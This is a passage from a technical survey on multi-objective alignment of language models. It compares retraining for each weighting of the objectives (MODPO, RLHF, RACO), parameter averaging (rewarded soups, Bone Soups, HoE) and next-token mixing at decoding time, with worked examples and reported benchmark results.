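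*MetaAligner* (2024) uses the name MODPO for a baseline built with a different method, which trains one model for all objectives at once. That baseline's results are therefore not evidence about training a separate model for each weighting.

### How the two routes compare

Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO and multi-objective RLHF models on 10,000 BeaverTails examples, at six weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. They relabelled the comparisons with two public reward models and scored the trained models with the same two, so that the true preferences were known. MODPO's front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's. It was generally ahead on helpfulness and slightly behind on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals are easy to find through reinforcement learning. At $\beta$ = 0.1 the two methods diverged about equally from the reference model. At $\beta$ = 0.5 MODPO had a larger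 lead but also diverged slightly more. MODPO also did better than DPO loss weighting and the averaging of DPO-trained experts at both values of $\beta$.

The gap was wider on questions about Wikipedia passages, which Zhou and colleagues tested at four weightings. MODPO was ahead for every pair of objectives, especially when one reward was for relevance or factual accuracy. These rewards are either +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, and they suspect that combining them with a continuous score made reinforcement learning noisier.

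MODPO also took less compute than reinforcement learning. Each model took 4.0 GPU hours on BeaverTails, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and 9.4 on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 34.0. Training six BeaverTails models would therefore take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning.

Both methods are meant to produce the same model, so if their fronts differ for reasons other than the rewards they learned, at least one method did not produce it. Many comparisons use multi-objective RLHF as their only retrained baseline, so an averaged model that matches it may still be worse than what retraining could achieve.

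### Why real runs fall short

One reason is that runs are short. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems for one objective at a time. Response length reached its best value after about 165 steps, but clarity took more than 240. If every run stops at the same step, some weightings will be closer to their optimum than others. A fixed compute budget makes this worse, because each added weighting leaves fewer updates for the rest.

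When rewards have different scales, a run can train for a different weighting from the one intended. Standardising the scores beforehand does not fully prevent this, because the spread of each reward changes as the model learns.

The objectives can also pull the parameters in opposite directions. An objective's gradient is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and training follows the weighted sum of the gradients. When two gradients are nearly opposite, they mostly cancel and the parameters barely change. The gradients should cancel at the optimum, but they can also cancel at a worse point, where training gets stuck.

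Training results also depend on chance. Lu and colleagues found that runs of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, converged at quite different speeds even with identical settings. They ran each configuration three times and reported the fastest run. When each weighting has its own model, every point on the front comes from a separate run, so one unlucky run leaves a dent. With parameter averaging, all the points come from the same few experts, so an unlucky run tends to shift many of them together and the front looks smooth even when it is wrong.

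Finally, the grid of weightings is coarse, which lowers the front's hypervolume. Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third for three objectives, and even that requires ten models.

### Changing the rewards during training

Lu and colleagues tried to improve on fixed weightings by changing the rewards during training. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems for accuracy, short responses and clear step-by-step reasoning. The fixed baselines used three weightings: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), an even split, and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

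Their hypervolume-guided method keeps the user's weighting. After each update, it tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume the new scores add to the best ones so far. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

which is 0.5 when the model has made no progress and approaches 2 when it has made a lot. Productive steps therefore lead to larger updates.

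They compared this method with fixed rewards for three weightings and three training algorithms. The method was better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and results were mixed in the other five. One of those four wins used GRPO, which in its standard form divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread. That division cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards, so the method may not explain the win.

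The gradient-based method needs no weighting from the user. It starts from an even split and increases an objective's share when its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, each step multiplies the share $w_i$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

and rescales the shares to sum to 1, where $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of change. In the experiments, the share for short responses soon fell to about 0.2, since that objective is easy to learn, while the share for accuracy kept rising.

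With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy and gave shorter, clearer responses than all three. It reached its front after 63 steps on average, compared with 72 for the baselines. But the fixed baselines had also done much better in the hypervolume experiments, where the learning-rate schedule and some other settings were different:

| GRPO run | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
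|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), settings of the hypervolume experiments | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), settings of the gradient experiments | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based, settings of the gradient experiments | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Ordinary tuning thus closed nearly the whole gap. In older comparisons too, a per-weighting baseline with default settings may perform far below what the same method can achieve when tuned.

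The results carry over less well to objectives like helpfulness and harmlessness, because accuracy and clarity reinforced each other in these experiments. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on two other models, where shorter responses were less accurate. Their fronts also consist of checkpoints saved during training rather than models for different weightings, and the gradient-based method does not let users choose the balance between objectives.

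### Correcting for conflicting gradients

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from DPO loss weighting and changes the direction of each update. Its method, RACO, adds the objectives' gradients according to the weighting, then searches near this weighted gradient for a direction that does more for whichever objective would improve least. This correction comes from an earlier method for training one network on several tasks, and it can overemphasize an objective the user cares less about. With a weighting of (0.8, 0.2), for example, it may put most of its emphasis on the second objective. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its share of the weighting, so a proposed correction of (0.3, 0.7) would become (0.3, 0.2).

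Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives produced opposite updates. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five weightings from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), and RACO had the best front on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also improved their brevity. The cap helped most at the two extreme weightings.

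The results on BeaverTails were less consistent. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of two baselines on four models. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO's win rate was between 53% and 77% in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, its win rate was slightly below 50% in three of the eight, and with a harmlessness weight of 0.8, its lowest win rate was 43%.

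Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can settle only at points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Plain loss weighting targets the same points, so RACO's advantage must come from finding a better one or reaching one sooner. The proof does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal model, and it assumes gradients computed on all the data, while the experiments used small batches. Part of the gain may also come from tuning, because Chen and colleagues chose the size of RACO's correction separately for each model family, and a correction of zero is plain loss weighting.

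RACO's results weaken older comparisons that used DPO loss weighting as the retrained baseline. They are less relevant to multi-objective RLHF, which Chen and colleagues did not run and which has a different optimum.

Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-lenient consensus, addresses conflicts between objectives during reinforcement learning. It uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a piece of text turned out for an objective than the model's training network had predicted. Ordinary training takes a weighted sum of the advantages, but Pareto-lenient consensus first shrinks an objective's negative advantage if the other objectives gain. With two objectives, it multiplies the negative advantage by $2\sigma(-S/\tau)$, where $S$ is the other objective's advantage and $\tau$ sets how gradual the effect is.

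Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness. With an even weighting, the plain sum is −0.25, so training makes the token less likely. At $\tau$ = 0.5 the sum is about −0.02, and at $\tau$ = 0.05 it is 0.25, so training makes the token more likely. The idea is to let one objective get worse temporarily if this leads to a better balance later.

It is doubtful whether the method can detect when this is worthwhile. Tan and colleagues consider training stuck if the gradients cancel but the other objectives could still gain at the expense of one. That is also true of the best possible model for a weighting, where conflicting gradients cancel without being zero. The method could therefore push a model away from its optimum as well as free one that is stuck. Their proof that the effect fades assumes that advantages shrink towards zero near the end of training.

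The experimental support is also limited. The only comparison with plain weighted-sum training is a run with the adjustment switched off, which levelled off at lower rewards. On humour and helpfulness, the combined score varied irregularly with $\tau$ (2.72 at $\tau$ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5), which suggests a good deal of noise between runs. Plain PPO baselines in older work may well have stopped too early, but these experiments do not show by how much.

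### Training a whole set of models together

An earlier approach drops weightings altogether. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several models jointly so that their combined hypervolume is as large as possible. For two models with scores $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, measured from (0, 0), the method, HaM, maximises

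$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - \min(a_1, a_2)\,\min(b_1, b_2).$$

The first two terms reward good models, and the last subtracts the overlap, which encourages the models to differ. The scores in the formula measure how likely each model is to produce a fixed set of responses, with highly rewarded responses counting for more, so they are not average rewards. To save memory, the models share everything except their final layer.

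Mukherjee and colleagues compared five jointly trained models with five models trained separately on weighted sums of the same scores. They used OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and three pairs of objectives. HaM's front dominated the separately trained models' front in six of nine comparisons. They grouped 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted a point for each model on each cluster, so a good point may reflect easy prompts. They did not run multi-objective RLHF, reasoning that Rewards-in-Context had already outperformed it.

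HaM nevertheless reveals a weakness in comparisons by hypervolume, because evenly spaced weightings need not produce evenly spaced models. In an extreme case, the true front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The best model for every weighting except the even one is then at one end of the line, and all models on the line are equally good for the even weighting. Five perfectly trained models, one per weighting, have a hypervolume of at most 0.25 from (0, 0), while five points spread evenly along the line have 0.375. An older comparison may therefore show an averaged or conditioned model ahead of retraining on hypervolume even though it is no better at any weighting. Comparing the weighted sums at each weighting would reveal this.

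## Averaging the parameters of single-objective models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, set out the best-known form of parameter averaging, which has three steps:

1. Take one model that has already learned to follow instructions.
2. Make a copy for each objective and run ordinary RLHF on each copy, using only that objective's reward. The results are the experts $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_M$, where $\theta_m$ stands for all the parameters of expert $m$.
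3. For a user's weighting, choose non-negative coefficients $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_M$ that sum to 1, and run a single model with the parameters $\lambda_1\theta_1 + \ldots + \lambda_M\theta_M$.

The simplest choice is to set each model's coefficient to the weight of its objective. The alternative is to try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set with the highest weighted reward. Neither method requires more training. In a BeaverTails comparison by Lee and colleagues, training two experts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, took 18.5 GPU hours, while training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 101.9.

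A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained from scratch usually produces one that does not work. Rame and colleagues attribute the method's success to the common starting model. Alignment training moves the parameters only a short distance from that model, and within that distance, averaging parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' predictions.

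### Two hypotheses about the path between experts

As the coefficients change, the averaged model moves along a straight path (or, with three or more experts, across a flat region) between the experts. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses about the models found there. The straight-line hypothesis is that every score is at least as high as the same average of the experts' scores. If $J_m(\theta)$ is a model's average score on objective $m$, then

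$$J_m\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, J_m(\theta_i) \qquad \text{for every objective } m.$$

The right-hand side is the score a developer would get by picking one expert at random for each prompt, with probabilities equal to the coefficients. An averaged model that scores lower on every objective is therefore worse than choosing between the experts at random in this way.

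The Pareto hypothesis is much stronger: the averaged models are Pareto-optimal and together cover the whole front. For every weighting of the objectives, some set of averaging coefficients would then give the best possible model, though the coefficients need not equal the weighting. Here "optimal" means optimal among the models that the same training procedure can produce. The natural test is to compare averaging with training a separate model for each weighting under identical settings.

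### Tests against per-weighting training

Rame and colleagues ran their text experiments on LLaMA-7B, training adapters with PPO. They compared full fronts on two summarization tasks, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. For images, they trained a captioning model on two measures of overlap with human captions: BLEU1, which emphasises precision, and ROUGE, which emphasises recall. They calculated hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in this table.

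| Task | Averaging | Per-weighting training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was about 8% worse on news, 1% better on Reddit posts and about the same on captions. In the captioning experiment, setting the coefficients equal to the weighting was close to the best choice.

The other text tasks were answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For these, the retrained baseline was a single model trained on an even mixture of two rewards, and the front from parameter averaging passed through that model's scores. These are easier tests than trading helpfulness against harmlessness, because the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built.

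Rame and colleagues trained a 2.2-billion-parameter image generator separately for two reward models of aesthetic quality, one based on photographs and the other on a mixture of real-life and manga images. Averaging the two resulting experts gave a better front than retraining. However, averages that gave the manga expert a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 also beat the photography expert on the photography reward. The photography expert had evidently not reached its optimum, and the retrained models may not have reached theirs either.

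Averaging did less well in two other experiments. When a simulated humanoid had to trade speed against caution, a model trained for an equal weighting of the two objectives was slightly better than the front from averaging. When the task was to locate small, medium and large objects in images, an equal average of the three expert models only matched the starting model, and retraining on the mixture did no better.

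When both methods use the same algorithm and settings, averaging parameters can come close to training a separate model for each weighting of the objectives, though not necessarily to the best model that such training could produce.

### Why the best model can lie off the path

Averaging works poorly when one objective is much more sensitive to a parameter than another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a "model" that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

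$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The first expert is at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), where each has a reward of 0 on its own objective. For the even weighting, their average is (2, 0), with a weighted reward of −3.5. The best model is at (2, −0.6), with a weighted reward of −2.6. Its $y$ is lower than the average's because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first.

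Using coefficients that differ from the weighting can raise the weighted reward, but not to the optimum. The best point on the line between the experts has coefficients of 2/7 and 5/7 and a weighted reward of −2.86.

The straight-line hypothesis holds in this example, since both rewards stay above the straight line along the whole path. The Pareto hypothesis fails because the average at (2, 0) has rewards of −2 and −5, while the point (1.6, −0.26) is better on both, with about −1.95 and −4.15. Rame and colleagues had proved that both hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards of this type, but an approximate result can still leave a noticeable loss.

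Shi and colleagues prove a more general negative result that covers alignment training with the usual KL penalty. Their counterexample has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. Each of three rewards gives one point to a different response, and $\beta$ is 1. The experts are tiny two-layer networks. Expert $m$'s only non-zero parameters are a 1 in each layer, and their product gives response $m$ a score of 1. The network then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities.

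Averaging shrinks the parameters in both layers, so response $m$ ends up with a score of $\lambda_m^2$ instead of $\lambda_m$. For the weighting (0, 1/3, 2/3), the best model needs scores of $t$, $t + 1/3$ and $t + 2/3$ for some number $t$. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these scores, and those square roots sum to at least 1.39. Coefficients must sum to 1, so no average of the three experts gives the best model.

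The loss in this example is small, though. Setting the coefficients equal to the weighting gives a penalised weighted reward 0.005 below the optimum, compared with 0.037 for the reference model. Shi and colleagues also chose the experts' parameters by hand. Their proof rules out a general guarantee for averaging but does not show that averaging trained language models loses much reward.

Their second example concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. An attention layer computes how relevant one token is to another from the product of two parameter matrices, the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$. Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices leaves the model's behaviour unchanged because $(-Q)^\top(-K) = Q^\top K$.

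The average, however, does change. If the other expert's matrices are close to $Q$ and $K$, and the altered expert has coefficient $\lambda$, the averaged matrices are about $(1-2\lambda)Q$ and $(1-2\lambda)K$. Their product is therefore scaled by about $(1-2\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the product is close to zero, and the layer's attention scores no longer separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

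Shi and colleagues compared averaging with next-token mixing on two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and one for factual accuracy. Averaging was about as good until they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one expert, after which it did noticeably worse. Ordinary alignment training is unlikely to produce such a reversal, because it would have to move the parameters far from their common starting point. The example is best read as showing that averaging depends on the experts' parameter values, not only on their behavior. If the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging is identical to next-token mixing.

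### How trained experts behave when averaged

Shi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and averaged their parameters at ten mixed weightings. Their published scores allow a direct check of the straight-line hypothesis. The table compares three of the averaged models with a lottery between the experts. Weightings and scores are in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

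| Weighting | Averaged model | Lottery | Weighted sum, averaged | Weighted sum, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.34, −0.55, 0.05 | 0.96, −0.28, 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.49, 0.22, 0.46 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.09, 0.58, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.60, 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

At all ten weightings, the averaged model scores below the lottery on at least one objective, so the straight-line hypothesis fails for these experts. However, the averaged models usually gain on another objective, and their weighted sum is higher than the lottery's at seven weightings, about the same at one and lower at two. The shortfalls are modest, and it is hard to know how much of them is noise without repeated training runs.

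The direction of the errors is more consistent. Helpfulness is above the lottery at eight of the ten weightings, and each time harmlessness or humour is below it. Users who ask for a given balance therefore tend to get a model that is more helpful and less harmless or less humorous than interpolation would suggest. Better coefficients might correct some of this. Another option is to combine the same experts by next-token mixing, which had a 12.8% higher weighted sum at the even weighting.

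### Bone Soups: experts trained on mixtures

Bone Soups, by Xie and colleagues, also averages parameters, but trains each expert on a mixture of all the rewards. The expert's main objective gets a share $\beta$ of the weight, and the other objectives split the rest equally. This $\beta$, called the skew here, is unrelated to the KL penalty. With two objectives and a skew of 0.7, the experts train for the weightings (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). A skew of 1 would give ordinary rewarded soups.

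The coefficients then have to account for the mixtures. Bone Soups chooses them so that the experts' training weightings, averaged with those coefficients, equal the user's weighting. For two objectives this gives

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{w_1 - (1-\beta)}{2\beta - 1}, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 - \lambda_1.$$

At a skew of 0.7, a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. A user who wants (1, 0) gets 1.75 and −0.75, because neither expert puts all its weight on the first objective and the formula has to extrapolate past the first expert. Of the eleven usual weightings, six need a negative coefficient at a skew of 0.7, and eight do at 0.6.

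Applied to the two-parameter example, the method gives these weighted rewards.

| Method | Even weighting | Weighting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | −3.50 | 0 |
| Bone Soups, skew 0.8 | −2.66 | −0.50 |
| Bone Soups, skew 0.6 | −2.60 | −0.87 |
| Best possible | −2.60 | 0 |

Experts that are closer together give a better compromise in the middle, but the method has to extrapolate further to reach the ends. Single-objective experts are perfect at the ends by construction in this idealised setting, but real experts are not. When Xie and colleagues trained T5-large to answer questions from given texts, models extrapolated from mixed-reward experts outperformed experts trained for a single reward, even on that reward. Training on the factuality reward alone also made the model stray from its starting point sooner, which forced an early stop. Xie and colleagues suggest that the errors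 of several reward models partly cancel out.

### How well Bone Soups performs

Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume in the usual way, where higher is better. The first three rows are for Llama-2-7B and the rest are for T5-large.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general quality of summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
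| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soups was ahead on all six pairs. On the question-answering task, it stayed ahead of rewarded soups with three random seeds, and GPT-4 preferred its answers when the objectives were factuality and relevance.

Solving for the coefficients matters as much as changing the experts. When Xie and colleagues averaged the mixed-reward experts using the user's preference weights as coefficients, the front for factuality and completeness was worse than that of rewarded soups. This makes sense because a user who asks only for factuality then gets an expert that was also trained for other objectives.

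Some of the gain may come from a step that Bone Soups adds after averaging, rather than from the mixed rewards. This step moves the model further from its starting point, by between 0.1 and 0.5 of the distance already covered. Xie and colleagues choose the fraction on validation data. The step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it could also be applied to rewarded soups, so a fair test of the mixed rewards would give both methods the same adjustment.

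The comparison with models retrained for each weighting is weaker still, because their fronts had only two or three non-dominated points while the averaged fronts had nine to eleven, which favours averaging. The retrained models had hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16 on the three question-answering pairs, lower than those of both forms of averaging. In the plots, Bone Soups is close to the retrained models for factuality and relevance and ahead of them for the other two pairs.

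### Sensitivity to the skew

Xie and colleagues choose the skew by training experts at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps and keeping the value with the highest hypervolume. This increases the compute needed to train the experts by up to 60%. On question answering, 0.6 was best for all three pairs in the short runs. After full training, 0.6 was still best for factuality and relevance, but 0.7 was best for completeness and relevance and 0.8 for factuality and completeness, though the differences were small.

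Bone Soups beat rewarded soups at all three values, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice has little effect. It also beat rewarded soups with all eight of the less regular sets of reward mixtures they tried. Lee and colleagues, however, report that the method's advantage comes with sensitivity to the skew. In their tests at a skew of 0.7, it was the strongest method for humour and helpfulness among those that combine experts at inference.

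One possible reason is that the formula can give large coefficients when the skew is low. For the weighting (1, 0), they are 1.33 and −0.33 at a skew of 0.8, but 3 and −2 at 0.6. If each expert's parameters contain independent random errors of equal size, the combined model's error is about 1.4 times a single expert's at 0.8, 1.9 times at 0.7 and 3.6 times at 0.6. It grows without limit as the skew approaches 0.5, where the two experts would train for the same weighting. Large coefficients also move the model further from the region where averaging is known to work. How much this matters will depend on the rewards and on how stable the training is, so a skew that works for one pair of objectives may fail for another.

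### Routing among merged adapters

Bone Soups still covers the whole range of weightings with one straight path. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, instead place extra experts along that range. Their method, HoE, takes existing single-objective models, subtracts the starting model's parameters from those of each one, and compresses the difference into an adapter.

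HoE then creates adapters for intermediate weightings, such as (0.5, 0.5), by merging the single-objective differences, which requires no training. The merging rule strengthens changes that help all the objectives and suppresses those that conflict, so the result, unlike a plain average, can lie off the straight path.

HoE handles a requested weighting by finding the nearest available experts and expressing the request as a mix of their weightings. For example, with adapters at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a request for (0.7, 0.3) uses 40% of the first and 60% of the second. The model adds the adapters' outputs, in these proportions, to the output of the shared base model.

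HoE can also include routers, which are small linear layers that decide how much each adapter contributes to each token. Each router corresponds to one weighting of the objectives. In one example reply, the opening words relied mostly on the helpfulness adapter, while later words relied more on the harmlessness and humour adapters. A fixed average of parameters cannot shift emphasis within a response, but routing requires keeping the adapters separate in memory.

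Li and colleagues' description of HoE as needing no model training applies only to the adapters. They train the routers with PPO while the adapters stay frozen, and the existing single-objective models also had to be trained.

On seven pairs of objectives, HoE's front dominated those of rewarded soups and next-token mixing throughout, and came close to that of training a separate model for each weighting. HoE beat Rewards-in-Context on five of the seven pairs. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with three objectives on two datasets that none of the models had trained on, and HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 comparisons.

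They also varied the number of experts, always keeping the two single-objective adapters:

- One extra adapter improved the front substantially near its own weighting, but the benefit faded quickly further away.
- One router without an extra adapter gave a modest improvement.
- One extra adapter and one router together covered nearly the whole front.
- Two extra adapters brought the front close to per-weighting training, though the second added less than the first.

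HoE still beat rewarded soups and next-token mixing when it used adapters alone. This suggests that better compromises exist off the straight line between the models' parameters, and that a developer can find some of them without further training. It is less clear how close these come to the best possible models, because Li and colleagues use multi-objective RLHF as the upper limit.

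## Mixing next-token probabilities at decoding time

Next-token mixing combines the experts' probabilities instead of their parameters, which avoids the losses of parameter averaging. The standard version is multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced. With perfect experts and exact computation, MOD would give the same model as retraining at every weighting. In practice, both MOD and retrained models fall short of that ideal, and MOD has sometimes performed better than retraining.

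### Why multiplying probabilities gives the retrained model

Suppose that each expert is the best possible model for its own objective. Its probability for a response is then the reference model's probability times $\exp(r_m/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to 1. Raising each expert's probability to the power of its share and multiplying gives

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(y|x)^{w_m} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\sum_m w_m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m r_m(x,y)\right).$$

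The shares sum to 1, so the reference model's probability appears once, and the exponent is the weighted reward divided by $\beta$. After rescaling, the result is $\pi^*_w$, the best possible model for the weighting. The calculation uses only the experts' probabilities, so a developer who has the experts no longer needs the reward models.

In a small example of this effect, there are three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, $\beta$ is 1, and the user wants an even weighting.

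| Rewards | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product | Retrained | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.631 | 0.085 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.358 |
| (0, 2) | 0.085 | 0.631 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.358 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.284 |

The last column shows the probabilities when a coin toss decides which expert responds. The coin toss favours the two one-sided responses, while the product favours the compromise, even though neither expert ranks it first. The contrast is much greater when the penalty for straying from the reference model is smaller. At $\beta$ = 0.2, each expert and the coin toss give the compromise a probability of only 1.8%, but the product gives it 58%.

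Averaging the experts' probabilities for whole responses is the same as choosing an expert at random for each response, so every average score is between the experts' own scores. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that an average of two models likewise can't be more accurate than the better one, although a product of their probabilities can be. In their tests, which combined two models or two prompts for the same model, products did consistently better than averages.

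The derivation assumes that all the experts share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. If they don't, the user gets a different trade-off from the one requested. Suppose the first expert was trained at $\beta$ = 0.1 and the second at 0.2. In the exponent, the first expert's reward counts twice as much as the second's, so an even mixture is the best model for the weighting (2/3, 1/3). Stopping an expert's training early causes a similar problem, because the expert stays closer to the reference model than its nominal $\beta$ implies.

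### From whole responses to single tokens

The proof concerns probabilities of whole responses, and there are far too many of those to rescale. MOD therefore applies the rule one token at a time. Given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, it computes

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})^{w_m}$$

for every possible next token $s$ and picks the token with the highest value. This is the same as taking a weighted sum of the experts' logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities.

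Shi and colleagues justify choosing a single response, instead of sampling, with a different statement of the goal. The response with the highest product of whole-response probabilities is also the most probable under the reference model among all responses with at least the same weighted reward. If another of these responses were more probable under the reference model, its product would be higher too, which is a contradiction. Picking the best token at each step only approximates this choice.

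The approximation matters when the experts' probabilities diverge later in the response. Suppose both experts begin with token a or token b, each half the time. After a, the first expert chooses c 90% of the time and d 10%, while the second does the reverse. After b, both choose c and d equally often.

| Response | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Exact mixing | Stepwise mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
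| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Exact mixing starts with the token *a* 37.5% of the time, and stepwise mixing does so 50% of the time. The experts have identical probabilities for the first token, so those probabilities don't show that *a* leads to a conflict.

If the reference model gives all four responses the same probability and $\beta$ is 1, the responses that start with "a" have a weighted reward 0.51 points below the others. Stepwise mixing returns the reference model here, so it gains nothing from either expert's training. It loses only 0.03 points of penalised weighted reward, but this loss can build up over a long response. Let $Z_t$ be the sum of the products over all possible tokens at step $t$. It equals 1 when the experts with a positive share have identical probabilities and is smaller otherwise.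 Stepwise mixing divides by $Z_t$ at every step, which gives too much probability to responses on which the experts disagree a lot. If the geometric mean of $Z_t$ is 0.98 along one 200-token response and 0.99 along another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is about 7.6 times higher under stepwise mixing than under exact mixing.

Always picking the top token can make the result worse. If both experts gave "a" a probability of 51%, MOD would choose it every time, even though the best response starting with "b" has a whole-response product of 0.245, compared with 0.153 for the best response starting with "a". Beam search, which keeps several candidate responses, would avoid this mistake. MOD's algorithm allows beam search, but Shi and colleagues kept only one candidate in their experiments, and they acknowledge that decoding by token may reduce quality.

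### Correcting the token-level error

The missing information is how well the experts will agree later. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, worked this out for reinforcement learning in general, with simulated control tasks as their application. They call the stepwise product optimistic, because it assumes that the best future rewards of both experts can be had at once. Carried over to text, their correction multiplies each candidate token's product by a factor $F$, where

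$$F(y_{<t}) = \sum_{s}\;\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})^{w_m}\;F(y_{<t},s)$$

and $F$ is 1 for a finished response. In the example, $F$ is 0.6 after a and 1 after b. The corrected products for the first token are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives a its proper 37.5%.

With perfect experts and a perfect $F$, stepwise decoding would match retraining exactly. But $F$ depends on every possible continuation and the weighting, so a developer would have to train a network to estimate it. Hunt and colleagues did this for pairs of tasks, and their corrected method matched or beat the alternatives on all the control problems they tried. They warn that the estimate becomes much harder to learn with more than two tasks.

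Sequential Monte Carlo, the method in the title of Chan and colleagues' paper, corrects the error without training anything. It writes several copies of the response in parallel, each with a running factor that starts at 1:

1. Extend each copy by one token drawn from the stepwise mixture.
2. Multiply the copy's factor by $Z_t$, so that it shrinks wherever the experts disagree.
3. When the factors have become too uneven, redraw the set of copies in proportion to their factors, which drops the weak ones and duplicates the strong ones.
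4. At the end, draw the response from the surviving copies, again in proportion to their factors.

In the four-response example, half of the copies start with *a* and have a final factor of 0.6, while the rest have a factor of 1. With many copies, the final draw therefore picks a response starting with *a* about 37.5% of the time. The method approaches exact mixing as the number of copies grows.

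Chan and colleagues also show that the token-level error can be large in real text. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then generated 200 completions meant to suit both. They scored each completion with the stepwise and the whole-response product, and compared both scores with the completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with this probability was 0.958 for the whole-response scores but only 0.090 for the stepwise scores, which is indistinguishable from zero. Stepwise mixing gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan". It gave too much to vague completions such as "a great guy", because the opening "a" is plausible after either prompt.

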